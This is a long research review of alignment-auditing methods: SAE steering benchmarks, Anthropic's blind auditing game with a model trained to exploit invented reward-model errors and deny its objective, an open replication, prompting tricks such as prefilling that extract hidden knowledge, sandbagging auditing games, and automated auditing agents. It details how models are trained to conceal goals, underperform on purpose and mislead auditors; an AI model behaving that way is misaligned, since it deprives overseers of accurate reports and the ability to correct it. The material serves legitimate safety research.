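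Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's published SAE scores. However, their own SAEs already scored 0.293 and 0.387 before any filtering, so the filter added 86 percent at one layer and 21 percent at the other. They attribute the higher starting point to a different sample of requests or an unstable judge. They also averaged the ratings across answers before taking the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower score than scoring each answer separately. For example, if two answers get ratings of (2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 2), scoring them separately gives 0 and 0, while averaging first gives (1, 2, 1), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. The filter also removes concepts from the SAE's average, while the prompting score covers all 500.

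Choosing which SAE features to steer with is still an unsolved problem. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several common statistical rankings and found that taking the top-ranked features was consistently suboptimal. Features that pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe steered about equally well, which suggests that the SAE had split one concept among several features.

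### The 2026 rebuttal

In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs. They replaced the automatic labels with Stack Exchange tags. A feature flags a post as having a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens. For every pair of feature and tag, they computed a match score that combines the share of flagged posts that have the tag with the share of tagged posts that the feature flags. They removed tags with fewer than 50 posts and features that barely affected the model's output, and kept the 50 highest-scoring pairs. They did this for eleven forums and two layers of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 131,000 features.

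They then steered with each of the 50 features towards its tag, choosing the strength separately for each pair. On several forums the average came close to AxBench's figure for LoRA, a common light fine-tuning method that had scored 0.602 and 0.580 on the 9B model. Prompting still scored higher, but the gap mostly disappeared on the concept rating alone, so the steered answers included the concept but were less fluent or followed the request less closely. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" to the model and do not recommend it for products.

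These scores are hard to compare with AxBench's. AxBench chooses the concepts first and tests every method on them, including the awkward ones. The rebuttal starts from the SAE's features and keeps only the concepts they match best, which are mostly everyday topics such as baseball. Prompting also scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's concepts, probably because Gemma understands simple labels better. LoRA might have improved too, but its score comes from the original benchmark, so the near-tie between LoRA and the SAE compares them on different concepts. The fair comparison is with prompting, which was run on the same tags and requests as the SAE and scored higher.

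The separate choice of strength probably explains little, because the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one for all features. Their own run on 100 randomly chosen features with the original labels is more informative, and its results were largely in line with AxBench's low scores. So AxBench seems right that the typical labelled feature steers poorly, and the rebuttal is right that a minority steer well. Even with the original labels, features selected by the new procedure steered better than random ones. Dropping the output test made only a modest difference, which is some evidence against Arad and colleagues' emphasis on it. The procedure did not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers could not steer well.

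They also criticised the judge, which is a language model. When they steered Gemma towards cavalry and asked it to reword the ambiguous sentence "The chicken is ready to eat", its answer mentioned a hungry horse, but the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A small trial with Danish students suggested that people score somewhat more generously than the judge, but not that the judge is biased against any one method.

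### When steering beats a prompt

Some versions of steering beat prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, a follow-up by several of the people behind AxBench, trained steering directions on pairs of answers with and without the concept. On the 2B model, their best versions scored 0.798 at layer 10, against 0.698 for prompting. On Gemma 3 27B, prompting was still ahead, by 1.547 to 1.269. Steering had a clearer advantage when the model was given one of 20 simple rules and the user then told it to ignore the rule. In that test, the written instruction scored 0.275 on the 27B model and the trained direction scored 0.734. Larger models gave up their instructions more easily, since they are better at following the user's. However, these methods don't use an SAE, and the training requires a named concept.

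The best evidence for SAE steering comes from a narrower task. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered models to write one of seven kinds of question about a topic, such as asking for evidence or for alternatives. On Gemma 2 9B, steering with 100 SAE features beat a written instruction on five of the seven. But the steering directions came from 10,000 to 16,000 labelled texts for each kind of question, against 72 positive examples per concept in AxBench. Morise also reports the best result over a grid of steering strengths, which gives steering an advantage over a single fixed instruction.

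### What a steering score is worth in an audit

AxBench gives each method a concept, which an auditor looking for a planted objective does not yet have. Prompting's win over SAE steering therefore does not show that a prompt would reveal the objective, or that SAE features would not help find it.

The scoring also marks outputs down for faults that matter little to an auditor. The guide to Beijing got 0 because it ignored the question about Montgomery, but anyone reading it would know what the feature does. The concept rating is more relevant for working out what an unlabelled feature means, and on that rating the rebuttal found SAEs almost level with prompting. An auditor could turn up features one by one and read the outputs. At six seconds per feature, the output test alone would take about 27 hours for an SAE with 16,000 features, which is feasible, but somebody would still have to read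 the results.

Steering is more useful once the auditor has a suspicion. Jørgensen and Hansen treat successful steering as causal confirmation that a feature's label is right, and mention safety auditing as a use. But this confirms less than an auditor needs. Suppose a model keeps adding chocolate to recipes, and the auditor suspects a feature about the preferences of reward models. Turning the feature up may well make the model talk about reward models, but the same would happen in a model with no hidden objective, just as Claude talked about the bridge without any secret interest in it. Turning the feature down is a better test. If the chocolate disappears and the recipes otherwise stay the same, the feature probably contributes to the habit.

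A null result is harder to interpret. The feature may respond to the concept without producing it, like the one for "primary", or the SAE may have spread the concept over several features, so turning one down leaves the others active. The steering strength may also be wrong. Steering is therefore better for supporting a suspicion than for ruling one out.

The auditor does not need an SAE for this test either. Once they suspect a preference, they can have a language model write texts about reward models for less than a cent, take the difference in mean activations, and subtract that direction while the audited model writes recipes. On AxBench, this method steered somewhat better than an SAE feature, though still weakly. Telling the model to ignore reward models is a poorer test, even though prompting steers best, because a model can obey whether or not it already had the preference.

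Prompting may also do worse on a target model than on plain Gemma if the target was trained to deny its objective. The results on users who override instructions suggest that changing activations depends less on the model's compliance than prompting does. Those results come from models that weren't trained to hide an objective, though, so the experiments in which Sheshadri and colleagues gave steering tools to investigator agents are more relevant.

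## The 2025 blind auditing game and the text search that could have replaced the SAE

In the probing and steering experiments, researchers knew in advance which concept to look for. The best-known test without that advantage is Anthropic's auditing game of March 2025, which supplies much of the evidence both for and against needing an SAE. Four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it, and one researcher, working alone with an SAE, found the planted objective in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues, who ran the game, later entered that researcher's query into an ordinary semantic search, which also found the documents that revealed the objective.

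### How Anthropic planted the objective

The target model was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. To give it the goal of pleasing reward models, Marks and colleagues had a language model write many documents about their 52 invented scoring errors. The documents imitate the text that models learn from early in training, such as blog posts, academic papers and webinar transcripts, and describe the errors as findings of a University of Oxford study that does not exist.

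Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) publicly released the whole collection, together with a copy of the model, in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, answers that end with film recommendations, and needless decimal places. They give lower scores to health advice that sends the user to a doctor. The only thing these habits have in common is that a reward model supposedly favours them.

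After reading about the errors, the model needed another phase of training before it would exploit them, Marks and colleagues explain in a reply on the forum where they announced the study. They fine-tuned it on answers that exploited 47 of the errors, then strengthened the behavior with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the answers its trainers want.

At this stage the model would readily say that it was trying to get a high score, so auditors could have finished quickly. Marks and colleagues therefore also trained it never to admit why it behaved as it did. One of the 52 invented errors helped, because the documents state that reward models give extremely low scores to any answer that acknowledges that flaws in training may have shaped the model's behaviour. Secrecy is therefore part of the objective, since it also helps the model get a high score.

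The model's use of the five held-out errors is not conclusive evidence of a general goal, because the documents had described those errors too. A stricter test uses a preference that appears nowhere in the training. The researchers put the preference, such as one for bullet points, into one of several news articles and ask the model about a different article. A model that copies any preference would use bullet points here too, so they repeat the test with the preference attributed to somebody else, such as an academic reviewer or a mathematician. Sheshadri and colleagues report that for Anthropic's model the gap between the two results grew by 11 percentage points during training. The effect is modest, but memorised habits alone would not produce it.

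### Four teams, one of them without the training data

An information barrier kept the auditors from learning how the model had been trained. Each team first investigated freely, then received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list any other bad behaviours with the same cause. To win, a team had to say that the model had learned to exploit systematic errors in reward models, and had to produce the list of errors.

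| Team | Access | Route | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, training data, SAE | SAE features | 1.5 | Found it |
| 2 | Model, training data, SAE | SAE features and prefilling | 31 | Found it |
| 3 | Model, training data | The model's answers and the data | 10 | Found it |
| 4 | Text exchange with the model only | The model's answers | Over 70 | Failed |

The auditors began with obvious methods, such as chatting with the model and cataloguing its many odd replies. Some asked it to rate its own personality, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter. This is a strong clue from a single question, although it doesn't show whom the model is flattering. Some wrote the opening of a private note about what the model should remember not to mention and had the model continue it. In a few cases, the continuation mentioned reward models.

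All three winning teams made their breakthrough when they found the small set of planted documents in the training data. They could then easily get the list of errors by reading the documents or asking the model what it knew about errors in reward models. The training against disclosure evidently worked much better on the model's motives than on its knowledge.

Team 1's 90 minutes, the most quoted number from the game, is the time of the fastest person in a larger group, who was singled out only after solving it. Teams 1 and 2 started as one group with the same tools. When one member solved the game alone, Marks and colleagues counted that researcher as team 1 and the others as team 2. Team 2 needed 31 researcher-hours with the same SAE, about three times as many as team 3, which had no SAE. Together, the two SAE teams spent 32.5 hours on two solutions, or about 16 hours per solution, compared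 with 10 for team 3.

The results don't show that the SAE slowed people down. Researcher-hours add up quickly in a group, since several people may follow the same lead at once, and team 3 may just have been good. The gap between two groups with the same tools was also far larger than the gap between having an SAE and not having one. Marks and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, since this was one experiment with four teams. Later work such as AuditBench, by Sheshadri and colleagues, replaced the human teams with an investigator agent, which can run the same audit many times.

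The teams' results match their access to the training data more closely than their access to the SAE. Marks and colleagues call access to the data crucial to the result. But team 4 had neither the data nor the SAE, so we can't tell from the game which one it needed more. A commenter on the forum also doubted that team 4 was as good at extracting secrets as professional jailbreakers, which would make its failure weaker evidence against questioning a model to find its objective.

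No team had an SAE without the training data. This is unfortunate, because an outside auditor who downloads an open-weight model and someone else's published SAE for it is in roughly that position.

### Giving the same query to a text search

Team 1's researcher ran the target model on sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the SAE features that became active. One feature's example texts were passages about errors in reward models, and these led directly to the planted documents.

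Marks and colleagues were astonished at first, because the SAE seemed to have extracted information that the model had learned but would not output. If so, an auditor could give any model a prompt about its motives and use an SAE to identify the harmful ones.

They later noticed a more mundane explanation. The researcher's sentence and the planted documents both discuss AI systems that behave in unintended ways. A feature for that general subject should activate on both in any model trained on the documents, whether or not the model had learned to act on them.

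A text search can test this explanation, because it does not involve the target model at all. The training data given to the auditors contained about 4.5 million sequences, meaning stretches of text, and the planted documents made up about 0.01 percent of them:

$$4{,}500{,}000 \times 0.0001 = 450$$

An auditor who read sequences in random order would read about 10,000 on average before reaching one of the 450 planted ones. At half a minute each, that would take about 83 hours. Marks and colleagues instead ran a semantic search with team 1's own sentence as the query, and it ranked one of the planted documents 20th. An auditor reading down the list would reach it in about ten minutes. This is unlikely to be luck, since the chance that 20 randomly drawn sequences would include a planted one is about 0.2 percent.

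Marks and colleagues concluded from this that the SAE was not necessary for team 1's win, because searching the same data for the same words would have led to the same documents. They also concluded that the win is no evidence that SAEs can extract knowledge a model is hiding. The second conclusion matters more for later audits. It might be reasonable to use an SAE as one of several ways to find a document, but the hope was that SAEs could find things that no document contains.

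The baseline's query was fair, because Team 1 wrote it without knowing the answer. But the people who ran the search knew what they were looking for, which made the relevant document easier to recognise. A blind auditor would have met it after 19 others, many of them probably about AI systems misbehaving in more familiar ways. An SAE feature makes recognition easier by showing several texts on the same narrow subject together. An auditor who sees five passages citing one obscure Oxford study is more likely to become suspicious than an auditor who sees one, though nobody measured how much this helps.

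### Where the search failed

An auditor often starts from a strange answer instead of a general suspicion. Suppose the model puts chocolate in an omelette, and the auditor wants to know why. Marks and colleagues found that a semantic search with the recipe as the query returns only other recipes, because the recipe and the explanation for it are about different subjects. The SAE did better. Most of the features that were active while the model wrote the recipe were about cooking, but some were about errors in reward models.

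This is a better argument for SAEs than team 1's win. The planted documents don't resemble the omelette, so the link between them must come from the model. Auditors also need this kind of link because it starts from behaviour that anybody can observe.

However, the result depends on the search query. The search failed when the query was the recipe itself, but an auditor who had noticed the chocolate could instead search for a description of the problem, such as "an AI assistant adds chocolate to recipes where it does not belong". The planted documents describe the habit in nearly those words, so this query would probably have found them. This kind of query would fail if the training data caused a behaviour without describing it, and in that case the SAE might have a real advantage.

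Marks and colleagues then switched the features about reward models off and on, and report that these features caused the model to add chocolate. A text search can't show causation, so an auditor who relied on one would still need a separate test, such as subtracting a difference-in-means vector.

Samuel Marks developed the argument further in a 2025 forum post, *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*. He cites the auditing game as a case where interpretability should help, because two explanations predict the same behaviour. A model that adds chocolate and names its Python variables unidiomatically might have two unrelated quirks, or it might have one goal that produces both. The SAE features support the single-goal explanation, because the concept of reward-model errors is active and influential during both quirks. Marks adds that the study did not show this to be the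 most effective way to win the game, and that some behavioural techniques also work well.

The people who built the model distinguished between these two explanations without an SAE, using the held-out errors and the invented news articles, but they already knew which goal to test for. An auditor with a list of quirks and no theory about them could not have designed that test. A feature that is active during all of the quirks would suggest a theory.

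The other case in which the SAE beat the search requires neither a query nor any odd behaviour. Chatbots process a conversation as one long text, with a marker where each speaker's turn begins. When the model reaches the marker for its own turn, usually called the Assistant token, it has not yet written any of its answer. Features that are active there regardless of what the user asked probably relate to the role the model is about to play.

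Marks and colleagues found 83 SAE features that were active on this token more than 90 percent of the time. An auditor could read the example texts for all 83 in an afternoon, and two of them, which concerned errors in reward models, would point to the planted objective. The secrecy training had changed what the model wrote about itself but had not removed the connection between its role and the reward models. Text search offers no comparable way to find the objective, because it needs a query.

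An auditor who found these two features would still have to decide whether they are suspicious. Companies train every commercial assistant with something like a reward model, so a feature about AI training might well be active on this token in an ordinary assistant. In this game the example texts described specific errors and how models exploit them, which is hard to dismiss as normal. A vaguer feature would be weak evidence until the auditor had checked the same token in a comparable model with no planted objective.

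### The planted documents in the SAE's training data

All of these successes depended on access to the planted documents, which an outside auditor would rarely have. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs on a corpus that included those documents and interpreted the features by looking at texts from the same corpus.

This helped in two ways. An SAE learns features for whatever recurs in its training data, because those features reduce the reconstruction error. Hundreds of documents about the same invented errors can therefore lead an SAE to devote a feature to them. Training on other text would not favor such a feature, and the nearest one might represent AI training in general or something else.

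The larger effect was on interpretation. When team 1's researcher opened the feature, the examples were pieces of the planted documents. The SAE was indexing the training data, using the model's activations where a semantic search uses embeddings. That explains why the two tools did equally well with the same query, and it means that both depended on the training data. An auditor could not have seen those examples without the data, and an auditor who has it can usually search it directly.

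So the SAE adds most for an auditor inside the company, who has the corpus but does not know what to search for. The SAE leads them to the relevant documents from a starting point such as an omelette or the Assistant token. An outside auditor of an open-weight model has no corpus. They can still run a published SAE on the model, but they have to interpret its features using public text, which does not mention the invented Oxford study. They can also look at where a feature becomes active in the model's own replies, which they can generate in any quantity without the training data.

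Marks and colleagues warn that auditors cannot expect a small part of real training data to explain everything that is wrong with a model, and one of them added on the forum that the explicit documents may have helped every technique in the study. A model trained on thousands of statements about reward models and chocolate can describe the cause of its behaviour, even if it declines to. If a model developed the same behaviour through reinforcement learning alone, it might be unable to describe it and might also have no feature about reward models.

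Even with no prompt, the target model revealed something about the reward-model errors in 2.4 percent of the texts it wrote. The same author called this an artefact of the training and expected the figure to be about zero if the documents had been mixed into the model's original training data. Another commenter thought that much of the method would fail if a model acquired its bad behaviour during reinforcement learning, because there would be no documents to find. Nobody in the thread offered evidence against this, and the game could not have tested it.

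### The open replication

Anthropic did not release its model, so outsiders could not examine it. In December 2025 Sheshadri and colleagues, including several people from the original study, built an open version from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on the same documents, then used direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the better one and lower that of the worse.

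They produced these pairs by giving the model ordinary requests and sampling six answers to each. For four of the six, they told the model to maximise its reward-model score and wrote the start of a secret plan for it to continue. A language model then counted how many of the applicable invented errors each answer exploited. They used the two highest-scoring answers as the good examples and the two lowest as the bad ones. They trained on 46 errors and held out five, as Anthropic had done.

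After DPO, the model exploited the held-out errors more often than before, so the objective had generalised. When the team instead fine-tuned the model on the high-scoring answers alone, it exploited the trained errors more often than before but the held-out ones less often. The team suspects that their filter had let through examples where a held-out error would have fitted but the answer did not contain it. Fine-tuning on these examples would teach the model to avoid that error, whereas DPO would not, because it learns only from the difference between two answers and here neither contains the error.

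The open model gives weaker evidence than Anthropic's of pursuing reward-model scores in general, as opposed to the particular errors described in its documents. In the test with news articles, it favoured the reward models' preferences over people's only slightly more than before training, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped.

The model is also a harder target because it was trained to hide its objective. The team had Claude interrogate it over several turns and trained it on pairs of answers in which it either revealed or concealed the objective. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the interrogator knew the secret or could write the start of the answer. The tricks that had sometimes made Anthropic's model reveal its objective, such as having it play the user, also stopped working.

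The team then tried an SAE that had not been trained on the planted documents. The interpretability company Goodfire had published it for the original Llama model, after training it on a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each feature, the team summed its activation on the Assistant token over all the prompts in their DPO dataset, then examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

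Feature 30277 stood out among the 20 because it became active in the model's replies exactly where the model exploited an error, such as at country populations in brackets, pointless decimals, film recommendations and reminders to vote. It was also active on the planted documents, both where they described the errors and where they mentioned the Oxford study. Sheshadri and colleagues infer that the model had linked its habits to what it had learned about reward models, and that an SAE may be useful in an audit even if the SAE was never trained on the target model's training data.

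How an auditor would interpret feature 30277 depends on which texts they have. On public conversations in the original Llama model, it is active mostly on technical and scientific content, such as chemistry terms, and on some text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label based on those texts would have skipped it. On the planted documents, the feature reveals the whole objective, but only someone with access to the training data has those documents.

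An outside auditor can get the model's own replies. In them, one feature responds to population figures, decimals, films and voting, which have nothing obvious in common. An auditor could have found each of these oddities by reading replies, as the teams did in the original game. The feature adds a reason to think they share a cause, which is the kind of evidence Marks hopes interpretability can supply, but it does not show what the cause is.

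Even this is somewhat optimistic, because the team already had the list of errors when they looked through the 20 features. A blind auditor would have to notice that the feature picks out exactly the passages that do not belong in the replies, while also considering 19 other features with plausible interpretations. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run an auditing game on the model, and they say they are unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team win one.

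A later forum analysis, *When are concealment features learned*, compared features with the same names as those in the replication at three stages of training, which were after training on the documents, after DPO and after training against disclosure. At each stage, it measured how much more active a feature was in replies that concealed the objective than in replies that confessed it. Two features associated with deflecting questions showed almost no difference at the first two stages. After training against disclosure, the differences rose to 0.040 and 0.012. This suggests that training against disclosure left its own trace in the model, separate from the objective.

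An auditor could not easily repeat that measurement on an unknown model, because it requires confessions for comparison, and a model that has learned to conceal its objective does not confess. A feature already reliably labeled as deflection would avoid this problem, since the auditor could watch for it whenever the model answered questions about itself. The feature would show where the model was being evasive, but the auditor would still have to find out what the model was hiding.

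## Questioning the model: prompts that bring out hidden knowledge

The most direct way to learn what a model is hiding is to get the model to state it. Asking outright seldom works, because researchers usually train target models to refuse. Marks and colleagues had a second language model write questions designed to make the target model explain its behaviour, and heavily penalised the target model whenever its answer mentioned errors in reward models. On new questions of this kind, the share of answers mentioning the errors fell from 39 percent to 3 percent.

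The secrecy training applied only to the assistant's replies in a chat. But a language model can continue any text, including a blog post or the user's side of a conversation, using the same weights. Marks and colleagues therefore suspected that the training had changed what the assistant discloses, but that the model could still reveal the information when writing as someone else.

### Three ways around the assistant

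In prefilling, the auditor writes the start of the assistant's reply and the model continues it. A well-chosen opening, such as the private note that auditors used in the game, makes the secret a likely continuation.

In the second method, the model writes the user's next message. The auditor supplies a conversation, adds the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. In the third, text completion, the auditor drops the chat format and gives the model ordinary prose to continue, such as a report on an assistant's strange habits that stops just before giving the cause.

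Marks and colleagues measured how often each method made their auditing-game model reveal its hidden objective. RLHF in the first row stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses reward models.

| Method | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling a private note | Answers that mention reward models or RLHF | 11% |
| Text completion, five openings | Texts that blame the habits on reward-model errors | 57 of 500 (11.4%) |
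| User's turn, after nine probing questions | Conversations in which the simulated user reveals the errors | 11 of 900 (1.2%) |
| User's turn, after 30 everyday requests | The same | 3 of 3,000 (0.1%) |
| Empty prompt | Texts that reveal the errors | 12 of 500 (2.4%) |

The prefilling figure was measured after the model had gone through secrecy training that included prefilled openings. Another 23 percent of the answers mentioned AI training in some other way, and 16 percent described particular habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes.

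Even the low rates are usable, because sampling takes little compute. At 11 percent, an auditor who draws 20 samples has about a 90 percent chance of getting at least one revealing answer. At 1.2 percent, the auditor needs about 190 samples for the same chance. Noticing the answer is harder. One team in the game tried the empty prompt and got a few long texts that briefly mentioned the errors, but nobody noticed the mentions.

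The model can list all 52 errors when asked about the Oxford study, so an auditor only needs to learn that the study exists. Prefilled answers sometimes mentioned it, so Marks and colleagues think an auditor could have won the game with text alone, although the team restricted to text did not.

The planted documents probably inflate these rates. Marks and colleagues trained the model on more than 500,000 of them after its ordinary training had ended, which probably made it more likely to imitate them when it wrote free text. To prevent this, they put a tag in front of every document, hoping that the model would imitate the documents only when it saw the tag. This only partly worked, since the empty prompt still had a rate of 2.4 percent. The rate for text completion was nearly five times as high, so the openings themselves do help.

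The documents also state the cause of the habits, which gives the model something to repeat. The AuditBench models fit this explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents about a behaviour confessed to it more readily than models trained on demonstrations, even after training against confession.

Any model will also make up a cause if the sentence it is completing needs one, so one suspicious completion is weak evidence. The team that used prefilling in the game drew hundreds of samples and looked for details that recurred.

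### Three models with small secrets

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared these methods directly with SAEs and other white-box tools in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained three kinds of model, each with a secret much smaller than an objective. The first plays a guessing game in which it gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows both an ordinary request and an instruction written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a string of letters and digits, but won't say what the coded instruction is. The third answers as if it knew the user's gender, for example by recommending the daily iron intake for women, but denies knowing it.

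A smaller language model played the auditor. The researchers told it what kind of secret to look for, and it had to guess the secret from one exchange with the target model and the output of one tool. Of the white-box tools, one listed words from the logit lens, another listed the words whose embeddings lie closest to the activation, and a third listed the words closest to the most informative SAE features. A fourth gave written descriptions of those features.

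In the table below, "asked" means the prompt demanded the secret, and "ordinary" means it was a normal request, which for the guessing game is a request for a hint. The scores for the word and the gender are percentages of correct guesses, so chance is 50 for the gender. The score for the instruction is a similarity rating from 0 to 100 for the best of five guesses. The researchers ran the black-box methods only on the "asked" prompts.

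| What the auditor sees besides the prompt | Word, asked | Word, ordinary | Instruction, asked | Instruction, ordinary | Gender, asked | Gender, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 1 | 42 | 13 | 24 | 50 | 52 |
| Prefilled answer | 4 | – | 96 | – | 95 | – |
| User's turn | 7 | – | 97 | – | 98 | – |
| Logit lens | 4 | 84 | 21 | 19 | 66 | 68 |
| Words closest to the activation | 3 | 85 | 52 | 49 | 58 | 56 |
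| Words closest to SAE features | 3 | 85 | 42 | 35 | 61 | 58 |
| Descriptions of SAE features | 1 | 62 | 26 | 20 | 87 | 85 |

The two black-box methods were almost perfect on the instruction and the gender. Among the white-box tools, the SAE was clearly best only on gender, where its descriptions scored 87 and the logit lens scored 66. On the instruction, the SAE did worse than a simple comparison between activations and word embeddings, and on the word it tied with that comparison and the logit lens. Neither the comparison nor the logit lens needs any training.

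No method recovered the secret word when the prompt demanded it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that the training had strongly suppressed that one English word, and that prefilling worked notably better when they asked for the word in another language. White-box tools failed instead because a model can refuse without using its secret, so the secret may not appear in its activations. When the prompt asked for a hint, the model had to use the word, and white-box tools doubled the auditor's score. An auditor who can choose the prompt should therefore ask for a hint and read the logit lens.

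In an earlier draft of the study, the white-box tools did better on the guessing game because the researchers had trained the models only on examples related to the secret, which biased their activations towards it. When the researchers mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, most of this unrealistic advantage disappeared.

The test is easier than a real audit in one way, since a real auditor doesn't know what kind of secret to look for. It is harder in others, because a person who could ask for several hints would often guess the word without any tool, and anyone can decode Base64. The researchers used an 8-billion-parameter auditor for the coded instruction because it couldn't decode Base64.

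### When there is nothing to confess

Questioning works when the model can put its secret into words. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studies sandbagging, a secret the model may be unable to describe. A model sandbags when it performs worse on a test than it can, which could hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute ran the auditing game with FAR.AI, a research non-profit, and a researcher from Anthropic.

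One group prepared five models and asked auditors to identify which were sandbagging. Two did badly on certain tests unless a password was present, and the other three were harmless. Both sandbagging models were based on Llama 3.3 70B, and when they underperformed they imitated the mistakes of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. One, called Cedar, sandbagged on nearly everything, while the other, Oak, did so only on computer-security puzzles that required tools. The group also gave some models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms.

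In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts to see whether scores jumped. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged all three harmless models and reported that only Cedar, which was not harmless, was fit for release.

Prompting failed to identify the sandbagging models because the harmless models improved too, sometimes more than Cedar did, and even when the prompt had nothing to do with the task. Having the models write the user's turn also failed, since the sandbagging models wrote incriminating text no more often than the harmless ones. The auditors also suspected a model that was only a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with added layers that did nothing, because they had expected a bigger model to do better.

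Taylor and colleagues suggest that imitating a weaker model may teach a model reflexes without any understanding that it is underperforming, in which case there would be no confession to extract. A model in their easier trial game supports this. It had learned from the answers of a model told to underperform and sometimes made obviously intentional mistakes, and the auditors caught it from its transcripts.

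Linear probes did better than questioning. The auditors built them from activations recorded while each model role-played an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the double negatives also triggered the probes, both in a harmless model and in Oak, and the auditors did not trust the scores enough to act on them. They tested Oak's probe by telling the model to underperform, and discarded the probe when the score did not rise.

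The auditors did not use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, knowing the answers, Taylor and colleagues ran Goodfire's published SAE for Llama 3.3 70B on the two sandbagging models. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which might have raised suspicion. But on ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, the top feature in the same tests concerned refusing an unethical request. Auditors who saw that in an unknown model could easily have mistaken it for a sandbagging model. The researchers remain divided on whether the SAE would have helped.

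Training the models worked best. In the second phase, the auditors trained a model on one correct solution to a test, written by a stronger model, and measured whether its score on the rest of the test rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors correctly identified it as sandbagging. They also cleared one of the harmless models, for a total of two correct out of five. They ran out of time to try the method on the security puzzles, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. Some harmless models also gained around 10 points, so a rise alone does not prove sandbagging. This doesn't matter to an evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do, because the training brings out the ability whether or not the model was sandbagging. Models that sandbag for reasons of their own may resist this training more than models with a password.

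### Models that keep secrets better

A common objection is that all these methods rely on models being bad at keeping secrets, and better models won't be. Marks and colleagues have this worry about prefilling, since a model that is better at correcting itself could write a revealing opening and then take it back. They are more hopeful about methods that use the user's turn or plain text, because secrecy training targets the assistant.

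Some evidence from 2026 supports the objection. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception* (Daniels, Moodley and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote instructions that helped the instruction and gender models mislead auditors. Auditors using prefilling, the user's turn or SAE features made confident wrong guesses, so SAEs were no safer than questioning in this test. The instruction-writer improved its text using feedback from the audits, which a real model probably would not get.

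Secrecy training can also make models refuse more. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares two versions of the guessing-game model and finds that the stricter one refuses far more often, while the other keeps giving hints. The results of Cywiński and colleagues suggest that when a model refuses, the word will often be missing from its activations too, though a refusal alone does not show this. Stricter secrecy may therefore hurt white-box tools as well.

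The best evidence against the objection comes from models that were not made to conceal knowledge for a test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked Chinese open-weight models 90 questions on censored subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests. Text completion outside the chat format was among the methods that most reliably increased truthful answers. One effective prompt gave a censored AI's reply and then the start of an unbiased AI's reply. The strongest methods also worked on the much larger DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, though none removed every falsehood. Prefilling increased the number of lies told by a model that always reasons before it answers, which is a serious limit because many leading models now do the same.

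However, the researchers preferred questions that these models sometimes answered truthfully. They also knew which subjects to ask about, whereas an auditor looking for a planted objective has to find the subject first.

A model can also leak a secret that it correctly refuses to reveal. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a prompt contains a secret, the model's harmless answers still carry information about it. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those secrets were in the prompt and had a known format, so the result does not carry over directly to an objective learned in training. But an objective has to affect what the model writes, so an auditor has something to measure even when the model never states the objective.

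The simple versions of these methods have so far added little against models trained to resist them. In AuditBench, an investigator agent using prefilling, the user's turn or text completion found the hidden behaviour in 34.5 to 35.0 percent of runs, against 35.5 percent with ordinary chat. The three methods did much better when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them, so Sheshadri and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to how the agent used its tools.

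## AuditBench: giving an automated auditor one tool at a time

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Skilled auditors are also scarce and differ a lot, so researchers can't recruit enough of them to measure what a single tool adds. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, replaced the human auditors with language model agents. Researchers can run an agent with and without a tool and compare how often it wins.

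### Agents on the 2025 game

Bricken and colleagues had their investigator agent audit the target model from the 2025 auditing game. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. Under realistic conditions, it found the hidden goal in 13 percent of runs. Its main weakness was sticking to early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent.

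Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. In reading-group notes on the paper, Boyer (2025) says an agent seems to need one or the other. That agrees with Marks and colleagues' conclusion that a text search could have replaced the SAE, and would help explain why the human team with neither tool failed.

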